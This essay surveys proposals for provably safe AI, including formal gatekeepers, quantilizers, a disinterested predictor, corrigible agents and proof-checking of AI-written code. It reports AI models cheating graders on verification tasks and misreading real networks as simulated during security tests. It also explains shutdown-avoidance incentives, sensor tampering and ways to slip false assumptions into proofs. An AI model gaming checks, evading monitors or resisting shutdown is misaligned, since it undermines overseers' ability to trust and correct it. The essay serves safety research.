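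For biology, the replies propose proving something narrower. Ammann suggests that one could prove a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body, by comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current abilities. Omohundro would have the synthesiser make only sequences from a list that a biosafety board has approved. This is far easier to prove, because the proof only has to show that the machine keeps to the list, while the board judges which sequences are harmful.

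Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general answers to the charge that the world is too complex. The first is that an AI system could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if accurate prediction is possible, in which case people can build accurate models too. It would be a mistake to rely on this, because a guarantee has to cover every plan, not just the one whose course an attacker has to predict. The second, stronger answer is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a written world model at least lets outsiders challenge them.

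Even an imperfect theory can make engineering much safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But a low failure rate is not a guarantee, and a superintelligent system, unlike a bridge, might search for flaws in the theory used to keep it safe.

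Ammann, a leading advocate of the approach, limits it to fields that people understand well and that chaotic effects do not dominate, such as power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. Ammann also limits it to AI systems that are dangerous but cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A superintelligent system might be able to do that, and Ammann offers no guarantee for such a system.

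### Noticing that the model is wrong

A monitor can sometimes detect a false assumption before it causes harm. Suppose the tank holds 40 litres and the system uses its full allowance. The original model predicts 43.8 litres after one minute, but with the old pipe running, the tank holds 45.7. A sensor accurate to half a litre would show the difference ten minutes before the water reached the limit, leaving the backup controller time to close the inlet and open the drain. This works only if the drain can remove water faster than the old pipe supplies it, which is another assumption.

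Ammann describes a design that also makes the proofs easier. Before each step, the gatekeeper checks that the backup could still rescue the plant if it took over shortly afterwards. If the next steps might take the plant beyond rescue, the backup takes over at once. The gatekeeper therefore doesn't have to show that the advanced controller will be safe forever.

Short periods also help with errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. A proof that covers $n$ steps then gives a probability of at least

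$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

that the system really meets its specification. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and each step lasts a minute, the guarantee for one day is 99.86%, but for a year it is only 59%. They therefore suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. The value of $\varepsilon$ has to come from outside the proof, and past experience may be a poor guide to it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create situations that nobody has seen before.

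Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but remarks that it would be pointless if its advocates really believed they had a guarantee. That is true of an absolute guarantee, but if the guarantee is conditional, monitoring lets the operators check its assumptions. Monitoring can't help if the harm happens before any sensor shows that an assumption has failed, or if the AI system can influence what the sensors report.

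### Security tests that were not isolated

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that a safety assumption behind some of its tests had been false. Before releasing a model, the company tests how well the model can attack computer systems without the safeguards that it puts on released models. Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The models were supposed to work on simulated networks with no internet access.

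Some of the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the test environments, and neither party knew about the open connection. As a result, models reached real organisations' systems. Carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would each have helped to reveal the problem.

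The false assumption went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, including one from January 2026 that the company discovered only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed that incident. The company then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. If so, the reasoning behind the tests was valid but rested on a false premise, as with the tank and the old pipe. Nobody had written a formal proof that the tests were safe, but a proof would have needed the same premise, so it would not have applied to the misconfigured machines.

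In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models' written reasoning treated the systems they reached as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. The monitor would have missed one of the incidents because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor meant to catch false assumptions needs evidence that doesn't come from the system it is watching. In this case, trying to contact an outside address from each test machine could have provided that evidence.

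### How ARIA's programme changed course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first, was to be the largest public test of these ideas. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

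ARIA dropped part of the plan in November 2025, when it was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI systems for the programme but decided to fund none. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised systems to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

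ARIA later cancelled a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems. The round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available. ARIA says on the programme's website that it cancelled the round because progress had falsified this hypothesis. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in the new thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

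These reasons do not include a failed proof or an inaccurate world model, so the change of course does not settle the dispute with Dickson. It does make this programme less likely to produce the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for. Some projects on physical systems continued. To model the supply chains of drug companies, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, which shows how much effort a world model can take.

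The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where the gap between model and world is smaller. Proving that a program cannot leak its keys requires a model of that program and the ways an attacker can reach it, whereas proving that an AI agent will never damage anyone else's computer would require a model of everyone else's computers, including their undiscovered flaws. Ammann also cites a good precedent: in a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

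Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, which would filter network traffic to protect the internet connections that now link power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. AI systems might write both the software and its proofs. In 2026 the programme invited applications from teams that would build and verify security-critical components, and from others that would try to break them.

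## Can a system be designed so that it has no reason to break its limits?

A gatekeeper, a world model and a monitor all restrict an AI system from outside, and any of them can contain a mistake, such as the missing pipe at the water plant. A mistake matters more if the system is searching for it. Many researchers expect a superintelligent system to search for mistakes whatever its goal, so some have tried to design systems that would gain nothing by finding them.

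### Why most goals favour survival and resources

Suppose a system's only goal is to keep the water plant's electricity bill low for as long as possible. It cannot lower the bill after the staff switch it off, so avoiding shutdown serves the goal even though nobody has told the system to value its own existence. More computing power, more money and control of more valves serve the goal too. The same reasoning applies to a system whose goal is to prove theorems or sell shoes. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking follow from almost any goal.

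The incentive to avoid shutdown can be large. If a system earns a reward of 1 a day, and each day's reward counts 99% as much as the previous day's, then staying on forever is worth $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$, while shutdown is worth 0. Lowering the chance of permanent shutdown by one percentage point is therefore worth a full day's reward. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that an optimal agent will not choose shutdown when staying on has a higher expected value. Giving the agent a reward of more than 100 for being switched off doesn't solve the problem, because it would then try to get itself switched off.

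*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarises two related results. In 2021, researchers defined power as the ability to achieve a random goal and found that optimal policies tend to seek it. In 2022, researchers observed that an agent can make maximum long-term reward almost certain only by controlling whatever might interfere, including people.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be wrong, and that building it with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. MIRI therefore wants governments to intervene.

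The theorems concern agents that optimise very well, and the incentive depends on the goal. An agent whose only goal is to fill one tank by noon has little use for ten more years of operation, though it may still resist shutdown until noon. The theorems also don't show that training produces an agent with a single lasting goal, but nobody has shown that it won't. Bengio and colleagues add that language models may acquire a drive for self-preservation by imitating people.

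A designer can try to remove a system's reason to break its limits in several ways. Quantilizers pursue a goal less aggressively, a disinterested predictor has no goal for the world, and Nayebi's agents have an ordinary goal but give higher priority to accepting correction.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It starts from a trusted source of actions, such as the plant's experienced operators, who would take action $a$ with probability $p(a)$. The quantilizer ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the total probability. It then picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to $p(a)$. With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the best 1% of what the operators might do.

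Discarding everything outside the best fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each remaining action by $1/q$. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was:

$$P_q(a) \le \frac{p(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the cost of an action. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

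A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted source. If operators cause a catastrophe with one command in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so with at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds even if nobody knows which commands are catastrophic, and even in the worst case, where every catastrophic command ranks in the top 1%.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better at the same level of risk. *when to use quantilization* explains why. If a strategy made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the trusted source does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the bound would fail. The piece also points out that subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the score is not enough, because a system that maximises the result still tends to settle on one action, which may be the catastrophic one.

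The guarantee weakens over many actions. At one command a minute, the plant's system sends 10,000 commands in about a week. The table is based on the assumptions that the operators' commands have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each catastrophe comes from a single command.

| $q$ | Average score | Highest chance of catastrophe per command | Highest chance over 10,000 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
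| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% |

The risk can be much greater when harm comes from a combination of commands. Suppose three commands in a row would burst a main, and operators give each one 1% of the time, independently, so they would give all three in a row once in a million tries. If each command is also the highest-scoring one when its turn comes, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will choose all three every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

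The system could instead choose among whole plans for the week. The factor of 100 would then apply once to the whole week, however the commands combine. But the best 1% of weekly plans are barely better than the average plan, because good and bad commands within a plan cancel out. With the scores in the table, the chosen plans would average about 0.508 per command, compared with 0.995 if the system chose each command separately.

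A quantilizer's usefulness depends on how often its trusted source succeeds. If the source succeeds with probability $s$, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about $s$ or less to succeed reliably, so the bound on catastrophe is no better than the trusted catastrophe rate divided by $s$. Operators who find a good pump schedule once in a hundred tries are a fine source. But suppose human researchers would find a certain cure once in a billion tries and cause a catastrophe once in a million. The bound on the probability of catastrophe is then 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. This is a serious limitation for a superintelligent system, since people want it mainly for things they could almost never do themselves.

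The proof also covers only harms. If ordinary actions often have both large hidden harms and large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may multiply the harms and lose the benefits. *When to use quantilization* concludes that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation keeps a bound. A system that imitates people could think faster than they do, but not better.

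*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a guarantee that also depends on assumptions, for the case where some states report a false reward. If an agent picks at random among 100 high-reward states and five of them report false rewards, it will usually pick one whose reward is real. The guarantee is much weaker if genuine high-reward states are rare, or if the agent has to spend most of its time travelling between them.

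### Learning whom to trust

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where the trusted distribution would come from. A developer would probably train a model to imitate trusted people, but the imitation would not be exact.

Suppose operators would never drain the reservoir at night. Their records can't rule it out, so a model trained on them might give draining it at night a probability of one in a thousand. A quantilizer built on the operators' true distribution would never do it, but one built on the model, with $q = 0.01$, could do it one time in ten.

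Cohen and colleagues show that more data may help very little. They study a common method for training language models, which rewards a model for doing a task but penalises it for straying from the probabilities that a "base" model assigns. They prove that if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people, an agent can get nearly the highest possible reward for a small penalty once something simple and unprecedented happens.

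For every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave identically until the new event and then maximise the agent's reward. No past observation can distinguish the two. The imitator gives more weight to shorter hypotheses, but if the second needs only 20 more bits to write down, it still gets about a millionth of the first one's weight. The agent can then adopt this unlikely behaviour for a penalty of only about 20 bits over its whole lifetime. With more data, the simplest events that have never happened become more complicated, but extremely slowly.

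The ideal imitator considers every computable hypothesis, which no real model does, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, in this way. Its base version tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited that. They call the result "not catastrophic, but it is bad". They propose instead an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In theory this would avoid the problem, but nobody can compute such an imitator exactly, and it would stop to ask for help in the new situations where people most need its help.

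### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is working on a system called the Scientist AI Predictor, which only answers questions. Given a statement such as "the tank will overflow by noon if the inlet opens now", it returns a probability. Bengio and colleagues want it to predict what agents will do, including agents that lie, without being an agent itself.

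A language model learns to continue text as people would, and may pick up their goals in the process. The Predictor's training data would instead record most text as something that somebody said, and only measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs as facts. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a record that this claim appeared in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ in 2025. The Predictor would determine separately whether the claim is true, by working out what best explains all the records.

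Training then pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and a fixed dataset. Developers must not reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its answers. If a false alarm makes the staff run the plant more safely, that improvement must not count in the Predictor's favour. Developers can add later observations only to the dataset for a future training run.

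Predictions can still affect what happens. A forecast of a water shortage might lead households to fill their bathtubs and so cause the shortage, while a forecast of normal supply would also have come true. When more than one forecast would come true, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses between them by written criteria, such as a lower risk of harm. As a guardrail, the same code withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by a set amount or more.

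The guardrail is useless if the Predictor systematically underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the risk above a chosen threshold even with the guardrail in place. They sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior, and prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

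$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the share within a band. After training, the share in every band is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, and so is the overall share. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

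The argument therefore depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, which random networks almost never make, and that nothing in training favors them. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires the guardrail to miss all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is $0.01^{10000}$, or $10^{-20000}$.

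Bengio and colleagues present the number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number depends almost entirely on assuming that the errors are independent. A network that has wrongly learned that reassuring messages are harmless might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason, and the share would then be closer to 1%. The argument about training is more persuasive. Removing any reward for consequences removes the most obvious way for a goal to arise, though a network could still develop one as a by-product of learning to predict. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly. A search for dangerous Predictors could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too large, but an unsuccessful search could not show that it is small.

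They also note that the theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, several Predictors interacting, or agents that use the Predictor as a component. The theorem measures danger using the posterior's probabilities, so if the data contain no sign of an old pipe, a Predictor can count as safe while the tank overflows. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is false at a water plant during a flood.

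Nobody has yet built the Predictor as specified. Bengio and colleagues state what the data-labelling step must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Their design also rules out starting from an existing language model, although they suggest doing so in experiments. The Predictor could be very useful for forecasting and science without ever acting, but the theorem no longer covers the whole system once someone connects the Predictor to the pumps.

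### A bound on harm when the right theory is unknown

An honest predictor can be uncertain about which theory of the world is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares such a predictor to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of which is correct. A vote is risky because the member with the correct theory may be in the minority. If the committee uses its most pessimistic member's estimate, it never underestimates the harm.

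Giving every far-fetched theory a veto would block everything, so the guardrail consults only plausible ones. It ranks theories by their probability given the data, and keeps a theory if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory always stays on the list, and

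$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\text{theories on the list}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory}).$$

The true theory has to be among the candidates from the start. For a realistic world model, its initial probability would be tiny, so $\alpha$ would have to be tiny too, and many pessimistic theories could still block actions.

This already happened in a toy experiment. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion. Even with only 1,024 candidate theories, all equally likely at first, a 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and the agent often caused explosions. For values in between,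 the guardrail did about as well as one that simply averaged over the theories.

Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, many agents died when the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. An agent that took 25 actions in a row, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, would die 93% of the time.

Keeping a list of theories can help the guardrail prevent sensor tampering. "Harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" predict the same data as long as nobody has tampered with the sensor, so both theories are likely to stay on the list if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to calculate the probabilities efficiently and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimates. The limits on filters weaker than the model they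 guard also apply here.

### Agents that put correction first

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi uses a 2015 definition with five requirements. The agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from asking, must not try to cause its own shutdown, must ensure that any successors it builds also obey, and must otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

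1. It waits for a person's approval before acting.
2. It keeps the off-switch working.
3. It makes only true statements.
4. It avoids irreversible effects, using a version of the penalty from attainable utility preservation.
5. It does its task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait. Waiting scores $+1$ and acting without approval scores $-1$, a difference of $2\alpha_1$, and Nayebi requires

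$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible size of the task score. The right-hand side covers the most the agent could gain from lying, causing side effects and doing the task better. An optimal agent therefore waits for approval, and in a single round Nayebi proves that it also meets the other requirements, except the one about successors, which doesn't arise.

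The single-round theorem still applies when there are small errors. The chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ combines errors in the learned scores with errors in planning, and $C$ depends on how far apart the weights are. With weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, a task score between $-1$ and 1, and a smallest side-effect penalty of 0.5, $C$ is 3.2. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the chance of failure in one round is at most 3.2%.

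For several rounds, the bounds are too weak to be useful. The immediate loss from misbehaving has to exceed anything the agent could gain from it later. The later gains include the bonuses for waiting, which give the agent a reason to stay switched on. Nayebi therefore requires each safety margin to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5),$$

where $\gamma$ says how much a reward counts if it comes one round later. The smallest margin is at most $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, so the condition can hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, which means that $\gamma$ is below $1/9$. Such an agent values a reward two rounds away at less than $1/81$ of an immediate one. It can hardly plan, and a superintelligent system that can hardly plan is not much use.

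The bound on failure over $T$ rounds also contains the factor $1 + 1/\gamma + 1/\gamma^2 + \dots + 1/\gamma^{T-1}$. When $\gamma$ is below $1/9$, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so even a tiny error in the learned scores makes the bound meaningless.

Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent never commits one of the failures, the probability that the meter passes $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For $\lambda = 0.9$ and 100 rounds, this bound is 99.6%, which is below 1, as Nayebi says, but too high to be reassuring.

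Training poses another problem. Nayebi's introduction describes the scores as learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorems need a limit on the largest error in any possible history, and tests on samples measure only average error. As with any proxy, an agent that maximises a learned score will tend to find the histories where the score is most wrong. Like a ban on false sentences, the truthfulness score does not penalise reports that are true but misleading.

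Nayebi proves, by reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break these rules. He also claims that a fast randomised check can determine whether the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. This is very unlikely to hold in general, because an agent could guess a random answer to a 3-SAT puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its chance of misbehaving is zero only if the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows a fast way to determine this for every puzzle.

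The single-round result is still useful because it shows that an agent can have a goal and yet prefer to wait for approval, as long as it does not look ahead. But somebody has to approve every action. At the water plant, people would have to make one decision a minute, and they may understand the proposed command less well than the system does.

### The analogy with cryptography

In 2026 Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work on designs of this general kind. They want to specify safety properties in advance and build mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan are cryptographers. Goldwasser won the Turing Award and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything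 else. Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute.

RESI models its approach on the history of cryptography. People used to invent ciphers, see them broken and patch them. Then researchers defined security exactly and invented methods, such as public-key encryption and digital signatures, that met those definitions under explicit mathematical assumptions. RESI says these methods have withstood decades of attack and enormous increases in computing power. It hopes to move AI safety in the same way, from finding and patching failures to preventing them by design.

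The analogy with cryptography holds for the kind of guarantee to expect. Cryptographers prove that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. This guarantee is conditional on the problem being hard, so they haven't proved that nobody can ever read a message. Impossibility results helped cryptographers find definitions of security that they could meet.

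The comparison with cryptography is weaker in other respects. A cryptographer can define secrecy as an attacker's inability to tell which of two messages was encrypted, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm or of losing control. The cryptographer also writes the whole algorithm, whereas training produces a network that may only approximate the one in the proof. In all the designs above, this approximation is the weakest part of the guarantee.

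Cryptography also works because the defender has a secret key and the attacker doesn't. A longer key adds little work for the defender but a great deal for the attacker. The key has no obvious equivalent when the possible attacker is the system itself. Cryptography relies on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard to solve, and a superintelligent system would be unusually well placed to find out if one of those assumptions is false.

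RESI responds to doubts about speed by arguing that foundational fields can advance quickly when the right people work on the right questions, and that definitions and partial results can help with current systems in the meantime. It plans to use AI systems throughout its research. It had not yet settled its working groups' topics when it described its plans, so its approach has no results to judge. One direction it suggests, verification and delegation, has a strong precedent in cryptography. In the 1980s, Goldwasser and others showed how a verifier with little computing power can check claims from a prover with far more, without trusting it.

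## Can people and weaker machines check a system that is more capable than they are?

A weak checker can supervise a much stronger system if checking an answer is easier than finding it, and often it is far easier. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. It held that such a map is always reversible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches volumes, is the same nonzero number everywhere. With $u = 1 + xy$ and $v = 4 + 3xy$, the map that appears in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* is

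$$F(x, y, z) = \left(u^3 z + y^2 u v,\;\; y + 3x u^2 z + 3x y^2 v,\;\; 2x - 3x^2 y - x^3 z\right).$$

The map sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it has no inverse. Anyone who can add and multiply fractions can confirm this in a few minutes. Showing that the Jacobian determinant is always $-2$ takes longer but is routine algebra. The Jacobian conjecture had stood in its current form since 1939. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* notes that the counterexample's brevity made it easy for other mathematicians to verify.

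### A small checker for long proofs

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. Edges join the corners of such a shape. The conjecture held that the number of edges one has to follow to get from one corner to another is never more than some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. An internal OpenAI model proved that it can be more. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the same question.

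The counterexample that OpenAI's AI found to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is too large for anyone to check by direct calculation. The smallest shape in the proof has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, according to an AI system that the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts consulted. That number has about ten billion billion digits. People can only check the argument, which runs to 57 pages according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts the result without having looked at the proof, because it comes with a certificate in Lean, a computer proof checker.

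Lean is a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Each step of a formal proof must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. One such rule lets the author write "B" after establishing "A" and "if A, then B". A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step against these rules in the same way whoever wrote the proof, so an author gains nothing by being persuasive.

Scientific American reported that a Lean certificate "all but guarantees" the correctness of another OpenAI proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. OpenAI is more cautious about its results without a certificate. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the company's notice that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". People can still check such proofs by reading them, as a group of outside mathematicians did for the result in OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry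 conjecture*. The group also wrote a companion paper to explain the argument. Checking proofs this way takes experts' time, and it works only as long as they can follow the reasoning.

Even with the kernel, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, which is fairly easy for a conjecture that fits in two lines. They also have to look for hidden assumptions. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or declare a new axiom, so a dishonest author could assume the conclusion. A short program can list every axiom that a proof depends on. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes a design in which a certificate is valid only if the kernel approves it and the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms and openly declared assumptions.

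The kernel could also have a bug, which a superintelligent author might find. Operators can reduce this risk by running a second, independently written checker, since a false proof would then have to exploit bugs in both.

### Software that comes with a proof

Engineers have long been able to prove that software meets a specification, but such proofs take a lot of work. *seL4: Formal verification of an OS kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the best-known example, the verification of the core of an operating system. The program has 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing it took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including the development of tools. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly.

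AI systems can now do much of the work of writing programs and proving that they meet a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models specifications in one of three programming languages and asked for both the program and the proof. The share of tasks solved by at least one of nine models was 82% in Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust that supports proofs, and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved considerably fewer.

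| Test | What the AI system had to write | Solved by the best single system |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025, Dafny | A short program and its proof | 67.5% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025, Rust | A short program and its proof | 30.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025, Lean | A short program and its proof | 17.9% |
| 423 of the same Lean tasks, May 2026 | A short program and its proof | 95.0% |
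| Part of VeriSoftBench, in Lean, October 2026 | A proof about existing software | 100 of 100 tasks |
| Vero, in Lean, August 2026 | All the code and proofs for a project with several modules | 27 of 43 projects |

The 95% comes from Leo Yao's master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), which Max Tegmark supervised. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of these 423 tasks in 2025. Under nearly the same rules, the newer GPT-5.4 solved only 24.6%. It reached 95.0% when Yao let it reason before answering, search a library of known theorems, and make up to 50 calls while keeping a record of its earlier attempts. So much of the improvement came from how people used the model.

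*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 achieved a perfect score on a 100-task subset of VeriSoftBench, which has 500 tasks.

Larger projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 projects adapted from real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects within the 90-minute limit for each. The specifications it missed tended to depend on facts about the whole project, which an agent must discover and prove before using them in many separate proofs. More capable models have come out since, so the figure of 27 is probably out of date. But even these projects are small next to seL4. GPT-5.5's median solution had 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof.

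The tests also show why a proof's author must be treated as untrusted. In Vero, the grader rejected GPT-5.5's work as cheating on 14% of the specifications that the model failed to satisfy. Bursuc and colleagues guarded against tricks such as turning off the checker with "sorry" or rewriting a specification so that it requires nothing. Ye and colleagues copy only the sections the agent is allowed to edit into a fresh version of the project before checking it, so the agent cannot alter the specification.

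### Deploying the code instead of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to write out the algorithms they discover as ordinary code with proofs. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that people run only this code and never deploy the powerful networks that wrote it. He says that if Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him for the program and verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

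Verifying the code a large network writes would avoid many of the problems with verifying the network itself. A network with hidden goals could not pursue them through a pump controller if the proof covered everything the controller can do. The network would still need containment while it was learning and writing code, and the proof would still depend on a model of the pumps and pipes.

Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that people could extract in this way grows with the network's intelligence. He observes that cats can't write code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, and suggests that a superintelligent system might manage far more. This is plausible, but a comparison of cats and people is weak evidence for a trend. The benchmark scores don't test the conjecture, because they measure whether a model can write a program for a given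 specification, not how much of its own knowledge it can write down.

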